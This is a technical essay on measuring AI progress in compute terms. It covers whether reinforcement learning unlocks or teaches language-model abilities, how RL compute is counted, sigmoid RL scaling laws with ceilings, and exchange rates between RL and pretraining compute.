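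Eli and Joel's forecast rests on many parameters that they had little evidence for, and on the gain for an "average task", which they admit is ill-defined. Toolformer has a CEG of 20 on factual questions and 1 on translation, so its average depends on the mix of tasks. If half of all tasks are like the factual questions and the rest are like translation, the geometric mean is 4.5. If only a tenth are like the factual questions, it is 1.35. The forecast also needs an assumption about how enhancements combine. Three enhancements with a CEG of 10 each could have a combined CEG anywhere from 10, if they all correct the same mistakes, to 1,000, if they are independent. Eli and Joel would rather measure combinations directly, on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, than rely on average tasks and CEGs.

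A newer example comes from *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects newsletter essay by a developer of the open model OLMoE. A second round of post-training raised the model's average score from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same. To convert this 13-point gain into a CEG, we would need to know how many points a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds on the same tests. The CEG would be about 20 if it adds 10 points, and about 400 if it adds 5. The essay's definition of post-training also includes high-quality text from the end of pretraining, so some of the gain may come from new knowledge.

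### Does reinforcement learning unlock ability or create it?

The essay goes further and classes RL as a way of unlocking latent ability. In mathematics, RL on a few thousand problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions. That would be surprising if RL had to teach the mathematics from scratch, but less so if the model already had the methods and only needed to use them more often. Interconnects says that post-training can teach new skills, but that it is safer to assume a skill was already covered in pretraining.

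Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea by giving models many attempts. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* in one attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of only 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is 92 per cent. If RL only makes rare successes common, the base model (the model before RL) should catch up with the RL-trained model when *k* is large.

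In tests on mathematics problems, base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters caught up with their RL-trained versions when given enough attempts, and then overtook them. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared on programming and visual problems, though most of the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell.

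RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256 if the model stops solving some problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time, and RL raises one success rate to 60 per cent and drops the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1 to 30 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest arithmetic problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programming tests are also hard to pass by guessing. Yue and colleagues have less evidence for their broader claim that the trained model's lines of reasoning were all present in the base model. They checked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers for only two competition problems.

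A single RL run can have a CEG above or below 1 depending on how many samples the model gets per problem, which is awkward for effective compute. At pass@1 the trained model matches a larger base model, but at pass@256 it does worse than the base model it started from.

### Evidence that RL can teach

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL teaches models to combine skills. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model what each one does. They then used RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including ones with more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not teach it to do this. The new skill carried over to a number puzzle, provided the model already knew the puzzle's basic operations.

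*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* suggests that the pass@k results hold only where the base model is already fairly good. It reports that the base model catches up as *k* grows with one function and, to a lesser extent, with two, but that the gap stays large with three or more.

Greater reliability could explain some of this gap without any new skill. If a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it completes an eight-step chain about once in 15,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is below 1 per cent. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the chain 43 per cent of the time. But reliability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a similar number puzzle and found that success depends on how the steps fit together. Models learned expressions that split the work evenly between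 subproblems before they learned deeply nested ones.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, started from problems that the base model could not solve. They converted an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no solution could have appeared in the pretraining text. The base model, which had 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts. Ordinary RL also failed, because it learns from differences in reward between attempts, and every attempt earned zero.

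They therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Training with partial credit alone also stalled, producing almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 training steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

For practical purposes, this model learned something new. The ability may have been present but very rare, since failing all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems shows only that the average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. At the study's default settings, the 450 steps involved about 350,000 attempts. But an ability too rare for RL to find without partial credit is latent only in a very weak sense.

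The method has limits. On a harder family of the same puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. In another experiment, with programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two familiar complications, but almost none that needed a different kind of solution.

### Where the first success comes from

Later studies disagree about how much a model must know before RL can teach it to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that RL extends a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains if the fine-tuning data include some two-part examples, but achieves nothing without them, even when the model knows the separate skills. This is in tension with the conclusion of Yuan and colleagues. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone stayed below 3 per cent on four-function string problems. A model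 first fine-tuned on combined examples scored 40 to 48 per cent, and RL then raised this to 50 to 61 per cent with half the token budget.

Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. Yuan and colleagues found no transfer from RL on single functions alone, and *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem needed both. Training on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On three-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. These figures are average accuracy, so they do not show whether the base model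 would catch up with more attempts.

These results fit together if we consider how a model first succeeds at a problem. RL needs an occasional success to reinforce, which may come from luck, partial credit, easier problems or worked examples. Each round of training then makes some successes common, which brings slightly harder problems within reach. Enough rounds could teach a skill the original model lacked, even if each round only amplified what the model could sometimes do at the start of that round.

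If the first success comes from a stronger model, part of the gain is distillation, and the stronger model's compute should be counted too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability, then used RL to consolidate what it had learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256. Yue and colleagues similarly found that distillation, unlike RL, raised the whole pass@k curve.

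### Which line RL belongs in

If RL only unlocks ability the base model already has, its gain is a multiplier on pretraining, capped by the base model. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on the same mathematics problems. That gap would leave room to improve, but more RL compute would eventually stop helping without a better base model. If RL also teaches new abilities, its compute is a separate input with its own returns, and the base model's pass@k is not a ceiling.

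The published experiments suggest that RL unlocks existing ability on ordinary mathematics and programming problems that the base model can sometimes solve, and teaches new ability on some problems that it almost never can. These experiments used fairly small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL, or RL in which a model acts over many turns, would change their result.

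The amount of compute RL now uses is a more practical reason to treat it separately from prompts and tools. InstructGPT's RL took about 0.2 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, so in 2023 it made sense to list RL among the enhancements that need little compute. Redwood Research guesses that o3's RL run used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. At that size, RL belongs with training compute, whether it unlocks existing abilities or teaches new ones, and a forecaster who also counts its gains as unhobbling counts them twice.

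## How much compute reinforcement learning uses and what it buys

Model size and token count are enough to estimate pretraining compute, because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model first has to write its own training text, and some of that text turns out to be useless. To count the FLOP of an RL run, an outsider has to know how much text the model wrote, how much of it the developer trained on, and what graded it.

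### From rollouts to FLOP

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or a close variant. At each training step, the model generates a group of rollouts, for example 16, for every problem in a batch. A grader scores each rollout, often as 1 or 0, and the training program makes rollouts that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

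Writing a token takes a forward pass, about 2*N* FLOP, and learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, another 6*N*. Some recipes also run a frozen copy of the starting model over each rollout, to stop the trained model from drifting too far, and this adds 2*N*. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts RL this way, so that a run with *T* rollout tokens takes

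$$C_{RL} = 2NT + 2NT + 6NT = 10NT$$

The total is 8*NT* without the frozen copy. With the frozen copy, it is 12*NT* if the training program also makes another forward pass to recompute the probability the model gave each token when writing it, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out.

These totals assume that the developer trains on every rollout. But if all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, none of them beats the average and the group gives no training signal. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, work out how many are left. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *n* attempts, the expected number of useful rollouts is

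$$n\left[1 - p^{n} - (1-p)^{n}\right]$$

Of 16 attempts, practically all are useful when the success rate is 50 per cent, but an average of only 2.4 are useful when it is 1 per cent.

Developers often drop the useless groups before the update. That saves the 6*N* per token for learning, though the 2*N* for writing is already gone. In a run with an 8-billion-parameter agent, *Divergent Paths* (2026) puts generation at 89 per cent of the FLOP and training at 11 per cent. If the agent had trained on everything, generation would have taken only 25 per cent. Working backwards, the run trained on about 4 per cent as many tokens as the model had processed during generation. (That count includes prompts, so not all of the rest was failed work.)

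Hard problems take more compute because the model needs more attempts to solve them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2*RND* FLOPs for a correct solution, where *R* is the number of attempts, *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of tokens per attempt. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, finding a solution takes about 200*ND* FLOPs on average, and learning from it takes 6*ND*.

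A grader that only compares the final answer with a known one uses almost no compute. A grader that is a language model has to process every rollout, which takes about 2 FLOP per token for each of the grader's parameters. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter grader that evaluates intermediate steps, so processing a token with the grader takes more than twice as much compute as generating it with the model.

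### Why GPU-hours and training steps give other totals

Developers publish GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, more often than FLOP. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP is hard because generation uses chips inefficiently. A model has to finish each token before starting the next, so a long answer takes one pass through the network per token, in sequence, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. On each pass the chip fetches the parameters from memory and does very little arithmetic with them, whereas in pretraining it can process thousands of tokens per fetch.

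Runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) typically used 80 GPUs, 64 of them for generation. The recipe has no frozen copy, so by the count above, if a run trains on every rollout, generation takes about a quarter of the FLOP but four fifths of the chips. Each training chip would then perform about 12 times as many useful FLOP as each generation chip. The true ratio is lower because the recipe filters out some rollouts, but a GPU-hour of RL clearly performs less arithmetic than a GPU-hour of pretraining. Spending figures don't track FLOP consistently either, as Epoch AI notes, because some workloads keep the chips busier than others.

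Training steps are an even worse unit. In most of the runs by Khatri and colleagues, a step took about 1.5 GPU-hours, but in their largest run, which used bigger batches, it took 13.5. Counting rollouts doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the parameters and needs no backward pass. Evolution strategies used 4.7 times as many rollouts as GRPO but fewer FLOP.

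### RL's share of training compute

Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The gap was even wider for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2 per cent of the 2.664 million used for pretraining, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

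DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero from the same base model using only RL. This took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues give as 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute. That matches 100,000 divided by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, so the figure is a ratio of GPU-hours. If RL performed a third as many FLOP per GPU-hour as pretraining, it would have used 1.25 per cent of pretraining's FLOP.

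By late 2025 the share was larger. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on a later model, puts post-training compute at more than 10 per cent of pretraining compute. DeepSeek used RL to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and programming, had the specialists write training data for the final model, and then ran more RL on that model. Comparisons between this share and another company's figure depend a good deal on whether it includes the compute used to train the specialists.

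American companies have mostly disclosed ratios between their own models, such as OpenAI's tenfold rise in compute from o1 to o3. xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. We can't work out RL's share of training compute from such a ratio without knowing how much RL compute the earlier model used. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes the RL as running "at pretraining scale", which could refer to GPU-hours, FLOP or just the size of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, and warns that xAI's statements are vague. If half of those hours went to RL, that was more than a thousand times R1-Zero's total on similar chips. Even in that case, RL would have supplied only a sixth of the FLOP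 if it ran at a fifth of pretraining's FLOP per hour.

Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could scale reasoning post-training compute tenfold every four months. Growth at that rate could not last long. If post-training started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. After that, each further tenfold increase would need a much larger total budget.

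The compute attributed to a run also depends on what is counted as part of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fine-tuning an open model on examples with four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Together these runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of which went into each version. RL also required several runs, because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work.

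### A scaling law with a ceiling

RL lacked anything like the Chinchilla law until Khatri and colleagues, who did much of their work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. Most of their runs start from a model with 8 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on worked solutions and then trained on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems. Every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each of these, and the average share of correct attempts is its pass rate *R*. They fitted

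$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

where *C* is the RL compute in GPU-hours and *R*₀ the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run approaches but never exceeds. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

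They call their best recipe ScaleRL. It combines existing methods, and these are its constants in four of their set-ups:

| Set-up | *A* | *B* | $C_{mid}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

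In the standard set-up, a run that uses ten times $C_{mid}$, or about 25,000 GPU-hours, achieves 99 per cent of the possible gain. More compute adds almost nothing unless something else about the run changes.

To test the law, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a large-batch run, then extended the run to 100,000. The new points lay close to the predicted curve. This was a fairly weak test, because by the constants in the table the run had made 93 per cent of its possible gain at the halfway point and 98 per cent at the end. The pass rate could rise by at most 0.03 over that stretch, while the ceilings from three repeats of the standard run varied by about 0.02. The mixture-of-experts run was a somewhat harder test, because the curve was fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked at 45,000.

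Still, the sigmoid did much better than a power law, the usual choice for pretraining. Fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0, but the run was levelling off near 0.65. Leaving out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 and left the sigmoid's at 0.645.

Steady gains from RL don't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its RL recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters, sustains long, log-linear improvement, but this could be the middle of a sigmoid.

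For forecasters, the most important result is that recipes have different ceilings. A recipe that leads with little compute can fall behind with more, so Khatri and colleagues advise developers to raise the ceiling, *A*, before improving speed. Longer rollouts and larger batches slow early progress but raise the ceiling. A larger model raises it most, and the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute.

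These results come mainly from mathematics, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A run that also included programming followed similar curves. Performance on outside tests broadly rose with the pass rate, but runs with smaller batches sometimes stopped improving on those tests while the pass rate was still rising.

### When the CEG becomes infinite

To compare two RL recipes in compute, we can solve the sigmoid for *C*:

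$$C(R) = C_{mid}\left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

This is the compute that a recipe needs to reach the pass rate *R*. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the old recipe's requirement divided by the new one's. If the two recipes start from the same model and have the same *B*, the starting pass rate cancels and

$$\text{CEG}(R) = \frac{C_{mid,\,old}}{C_{mid,\,new}}\left(\frac{A_{new} - R}{A_{old} - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

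As *R* approaches the old recipe's ceiling, $A_{old} - R$ goes to zero and the CEG grows without limit. Above that ceiling, *C′* does not exist, because the old recipe cannot reach *R* with any amount of compute.

Khatri and colleagues found an example of this when they changed the number format. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train the model on them run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, so small errors distort it. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

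Suppose for simplicity that both versions have the same $C_{mid}$ and that *B* is 2, close to the values in the table. The fix is then worth the following:

| Pass rate | CEG of the precision fix |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 0.51 | 3.2 |
| 0.519 | 9.5 |
| 0.5199 | 30 |
| 0.52 and above | Undefined |

Over most of the range of pass rates, the fix looks like a modest efficiency gain. Close to the old ceiling, the CEG roughly triples each time the remaining distance shrinks tenfold. The CEG is also hard to estimate there. If the ceilings are uncertain by 0.02, the old ceiling could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.54, so the CEG at a pass rate of 0.50 could be anywhere from 1.7 to infinite.

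The CEG of longer rollouts depends on the target pass rate, and ranges from below 1 to infinity. Using the constants in the earlier table, with both exponents rounded to 1.9, it is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.45, which means shorter rollouts reach that pass rate with a quarter of the compute. The CEG passes 1 at a pass rate of about 0.608 and becomes infinite at 0.610. Someone who compared the two recipes on a small compute budget would therefore conclude that longer rollouts waste compute.

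The Transformer's scale-dependent gains grow as a power of compute, so an estimate made at the wrong scale is off by a finite factor. When performance has a ceiling, however, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can become infinite at quite ordinary performance levels, here at a pass rate just above one half.

The ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from the complete ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model changed by no more than the margin of error. At a pass rate of 0.55, the fix therefore has an infinite CEG against their baseline but probably a small, finite one against ScaleRL without it. In the larger mixture-of-experts model, the fix helped again. Because no single multiplier describes its effect, a forecaster would do better to record ceilings and speeds separately.

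"No amount of compute" means no amount of RL compute with the same model and problems. A developer stuck at 0.52 could start from a larger model. The old recipe's compute requirement might then be finite again, but it would include pretraining compute, and adding that to RL compute requires an exchange rate between the two.

### How to divide an RL budget

Two developers with the same total FLOP can also get different results because they divide it differently. Wilhelm and Kao tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the budget roughly fixed and varying the share used for updating the model. With rewards set by simple rules, the 3-billion-parameter model's reward was highest when updates took about 72 per cent of the FLOP. The best share fell to about 44 per cent when a 7-billion-parameter grader set the rewards instead, because the grader used part of the budget.

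The preferred split changed again when they looked at accuracy on outside tests, but the differences were tiny. The best runs for the different reward types scored between 69.8 and 71.4 per cent on 500 problems, where chance alone would produce an error of about 2 points. They also trained only small add-on sets of parameters, so updates take less compute than 6*N* per token. They argue more convincingly for publishing the split along with the total than for any particular split.

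Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked more closely at generation, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. They count compute in rollouts, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens a model will write, and divide the budget as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a batch, *n* the number of rollouts for each problem and *M* the number of updates. The best *n* rises with the budget and then levels off. Small groups improve quickly and stall early, while large groups keep improving for longer. With 32 problems in a batch, groups of 512 rollouts stayed ahead of groups of up to 2,048 even at the largest budgets. The number of problems per batch mattered little within a moderate range.

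Large groups make the model more consistent on problems it already solves about half the time, and make it more likely to find a first success on problems it rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15 per cent chance of including at least one success, while a group of 512 has a more than 99 per cent chance. Khatri and colleagues found that group size had hardly any effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts and kept the total batch fixed.

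Cheng and colleagues expect the gains from more RL compute to level off when the model and the set of problems are fixed, much as a larger network stops helping in pretraining when the text runs out. If they are right, continued gains will require a growing supply of problems and a better base model, and a forecast that extrapolates from compute alone will be too high.

RL can scale quite differently outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores rose too unevenly to extrapolate, so they compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 241 points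 per factor of ten in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of its opponent would win nearly 80 per cent of the time.

The best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44, close to Chinchilla's 0.5. Scaling laws fitted on small runs held at ten times the compute, and Zheng and colleagues then used them to plan a Craftax run of 10^19 FLOP that set a new record for the game. They also mention an older measure, used by Hilton and colleagues in 2023, that rates an agent by the least training compute needed to produce an equally good one, which is essentially effective compute. This measure helps with dividing a budget, but because its unit is compute, it can't predict how well an agent from a bigger run will play.

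Even in Craftax, the trend broke down over part of the range, where the best model size fell as compute rose. Zheng and colleagues link this to a known problem in RL, that learning one skill can temporarily hold back others, and argue that some environments may not have a scaling law. A developer who moves RL from mathematics problems to long software projects would therefore have to measure the curve again, and might not find a smooth one.

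## Converting reinforcement learning into pretraining-equivalent compute

To put reinforcement learning (RL) and pretraining on one scale, we need to know how much extra pretraining would have given the same result as some extra RL. Write *R*(*P*, *C*) for the score of a model trained with *P* FLOP of pretraining and *C* FLOP of RL. If a developer multiplies the RL compute by *m*, the exchange rate is the factor *k* that solves

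$$R(kP,\,C) = R(P,\,mC)$$

The left side is a larger pretraining run followed by the original amount of RL. If *k* is 2 when *m* is 10, using ten times as much RL is equivalent to doubling pretraining.

The exchange rate relates multiplicative increases in compute, so it gives a different answer from adding RL and pretraining FLOP together. Suppose RL takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL then raises total training compute by only 9 per cent but has the same effect as doubling pretraining compute. If RL already takes as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 and still has only the same effect. Whether more RL is an efficient use of compute therefore depends on how much the developer already does.

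### Scoring agents in compute

The idea of measuring RL this way is older than reasoning models. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play computer games without pretraining. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20, so its score rises unevenly during training.

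They therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that a network of any size in the same family needs to reach the same score, so the family serves as the reference recipe. Measured like this, the learning curves followed a regular law,

$$I^{-\beta} = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{\alpha_S}$$

where *I* is intrinsic performance, *N* the number of parameters, *S* the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A small network eventually stops benefiting from more play, and a large one needs a lot of play before its size helps.

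Hilton and colleagues used only one training stage, so they didn't need a conversion rate. Their results still suggest that no single rate would fit all RL tasks. For a network of a given size to be the efficient choice, it needed about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2, a battle game, than on recognising handwritten digits. They think the difference arises partly because rewards in some tasks arrive long after the actions that earned them. In a toy version of the digit task, the number of interactions needed grew roughly in proportion to that delay once the delay was long.

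The usual FLOP count for RL leaves out the compute used to run the environment. Hilton and colleagues include it by replacing *NS* with (*N* + *N*ₑ)*S*, where *N*ₑ is the size of a network that would use as much compute per interaction as the environment does. This compute could matter if a model has to compile and test a large program.

### Both training stages in chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Shen, Li and colleagues, varies pretraining and RL together. Doing this with large language models would take many expensive runs, so they used chess. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. The model earned a reward only if every move of its solution was right.

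The main experiment covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The pass@1 scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty fit a joint law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{RL}}{C_{ref}}$$

*L* is the pretraining loss, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C*ᵣₑ𝒻 a reference level of 10^20 FLOP. The first term is the score that the model reaches with that much RL. The second adds or subtracts *g* for each factor of ten above or below it. The fitted form of the first term is

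$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

More pretraining therefore lowers the loss, which raises the score at the reference level, and also makes each further tenfold increase in RL raise the score more. The slope *g* rises by about 0.017 for every tenfold increase in pretraining tokens and by about 0.01 for every tenfold increase in parameters.

The straight line in log *C* only approximates the middle of the sigmoid law for RL, because most of the runs ended well before any ceiling. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, the law predicted that run's scores with a typical error of 0.02. When they left out every run of the largest model size, the error grew to about 0.05, so extrapolations to bigger models may be less accurate.

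### An exchange rate from the chess law

We can now set the two sides of the definition equal. Let *x* be log₁₀(*C*_RL/*C*ᵣₑ𝒻) before the increase in RL, and use primes for the larger pretraining run:

$$f(L') + g'x = f(L) + g\,(x + \log_{10} m)$$

This gives the loss *L′* that the larger run has to reach. To turn it into compute, assume that both pretraining runs are compute-optimal. By the chess version of the Chinchilla law, the avoidable loss then falls as compute to the power 0.252, and the irreducible loss is 0.412, so

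$$k = \left(\frac{L - 0.412}{L' - 0.412}\right)^{1/0.252}$$

The published constants are enough to calculate everything except the level of *g*, so the slope in this example is illustrative. A model has a pretraining loss of 0.50, and its score rises by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in RL compute. Its RL compute then increases from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP.

1. The score after 10^20 FLOP of RL is *f*(0.50), or 0.242. With 10^19 FLOP it is 0.05 lower, at 0.192.
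2. A better-pretrained model has to reach 0.242 with only 10^19 FLOP of RL. Its slope is slightly steeper, about 0.055, so it needs *f*(*L′*) = 0.242 + 0.055 = 0.297.
3. The function *f* equals 0.297 at a loss of 0.482.
4. The avoidable loss has to fall from 0.088 to 0.070, which takes 2.5 times more pretraining compute.

Ten times more RL compute is therefore equivalent to about 2.5 times more pretraining compute here. A slope of 0.03 would make it 1.7 times, and a slope of 0.07 would make it 3.6 times.

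The starting point matters even more. The next table repeats the calculation for a worse and a better pretrained model, with slopes adjusted by the fitted coefficients:

| Pretraining loss | Slope (illustrative) | Score before and after ten times more RL | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.034 | 0.056 to 0.090 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.192 to 0.242 | 2.5-fold |
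| 0.45 | 0.068 | 0.363 to 0.431 | 6-fold |

The exchange rate jumps in the last row because the loss is approaching its floor. More pretraining barely lowers the loss, so matching what RL still adds takes a lot of pretraining. The rate is also poorly determined there. Moving the floor by its stated uncertainty of 0.009 changes the rate from 6 to anything between 4 and 13. By the fitted law, even a perfect predictor of human moves would score only 0.68 after 10^20 FLOP of RL. If extra RL raised a model's score above 0.68, no amount of pretraining with the original RL would match it, and the exchange rate would be infinite.

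The value of additional RL also depends on how much the model has already had. From a loss of 0.50, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth 2.7 times more pretraining if it starts at 10^18 FLOP, and 2.5 times more if it starts at 10^19. The difference comes from the slope, because better pretraining makes later RL more productive. Pretraining is therefore worth more when a lot of RL will follow. A hundredfold larger pretraining run would raise *g* by about 0.025, which in this example makes every tenfold increase in RL yield 50% more. That extra gain depends on both stages, so a conversion that gives RL a fixed multiplier can't account for it.

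### What the best split implies

The chess results also allow a calculation without an invented slope. At the best division of a fixed budget, one more FLOP must raise the score by the same amount in either stage, since otherwise moving compute between them would help. Let *e* be the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of pretraining that one OOM of RL is worth. One extra FLOP is a fraction 1/*C* of the RL stage and 1/*P* of pretraining, so at the best split

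$$\frac{e}{C} = \frac{1}{P}, \qquad e = \frac{C}{P}$$

Using their law, Shen and colleagues found that the best split raises RL's share of compute from about 20 per cent when a 50-million-parameter model is best to 28 per cent when a 680-million-parameter model is best. Ignoring the small amount used for fine-tuning, those shares give an *e* of 0.25 and 0.39. Ten times more RL is then worth 1.8 to 2.4 times more pretraining, a little below the 2.5 in the worked case.

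These shares are approximate, because the predicted score hardly changes near the best split. The upward trend is better supported, because in the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share at the best points rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Starting RL early from a weak model was not worthwhile, but once the model was reasonably good, it was better to put a larger share of new compute into RL.

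All of these results are for pass@1. On pass@16, which requires only one success in 16 attempts, RL barely changed the larger models' scores and sometimes lowered them slightly, while more pretraining kept raising them. By this measure, ten times more RL was equivalent to no extra pretraining. On hard puzzles, RL made some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

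To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on mathematical text, saved 14 versions of it between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and ran RL on them. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those trained on more text improved faster. But all the versions were the same size, so loss and token count changed together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects as the chess runs could.

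The numerical exchange rate from chess should not be applied to text. Cutting the avoidable loss by a fifth, as in the worked case, takes 2.5 times more pretraining compute in chess but about 3.6 times more in language, according to the re-fitted Chinchilla constants. Shen and colleagues treat their exponents as a description of a controlled setting, with 81 possible tokens and exact checking, rather than a prediction for language models.

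### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Outsiders have only the data that companies publish about frontier models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used OpenAI's launch charts to estimate the exchange rate. His argument uses inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question, as an intermediate step.

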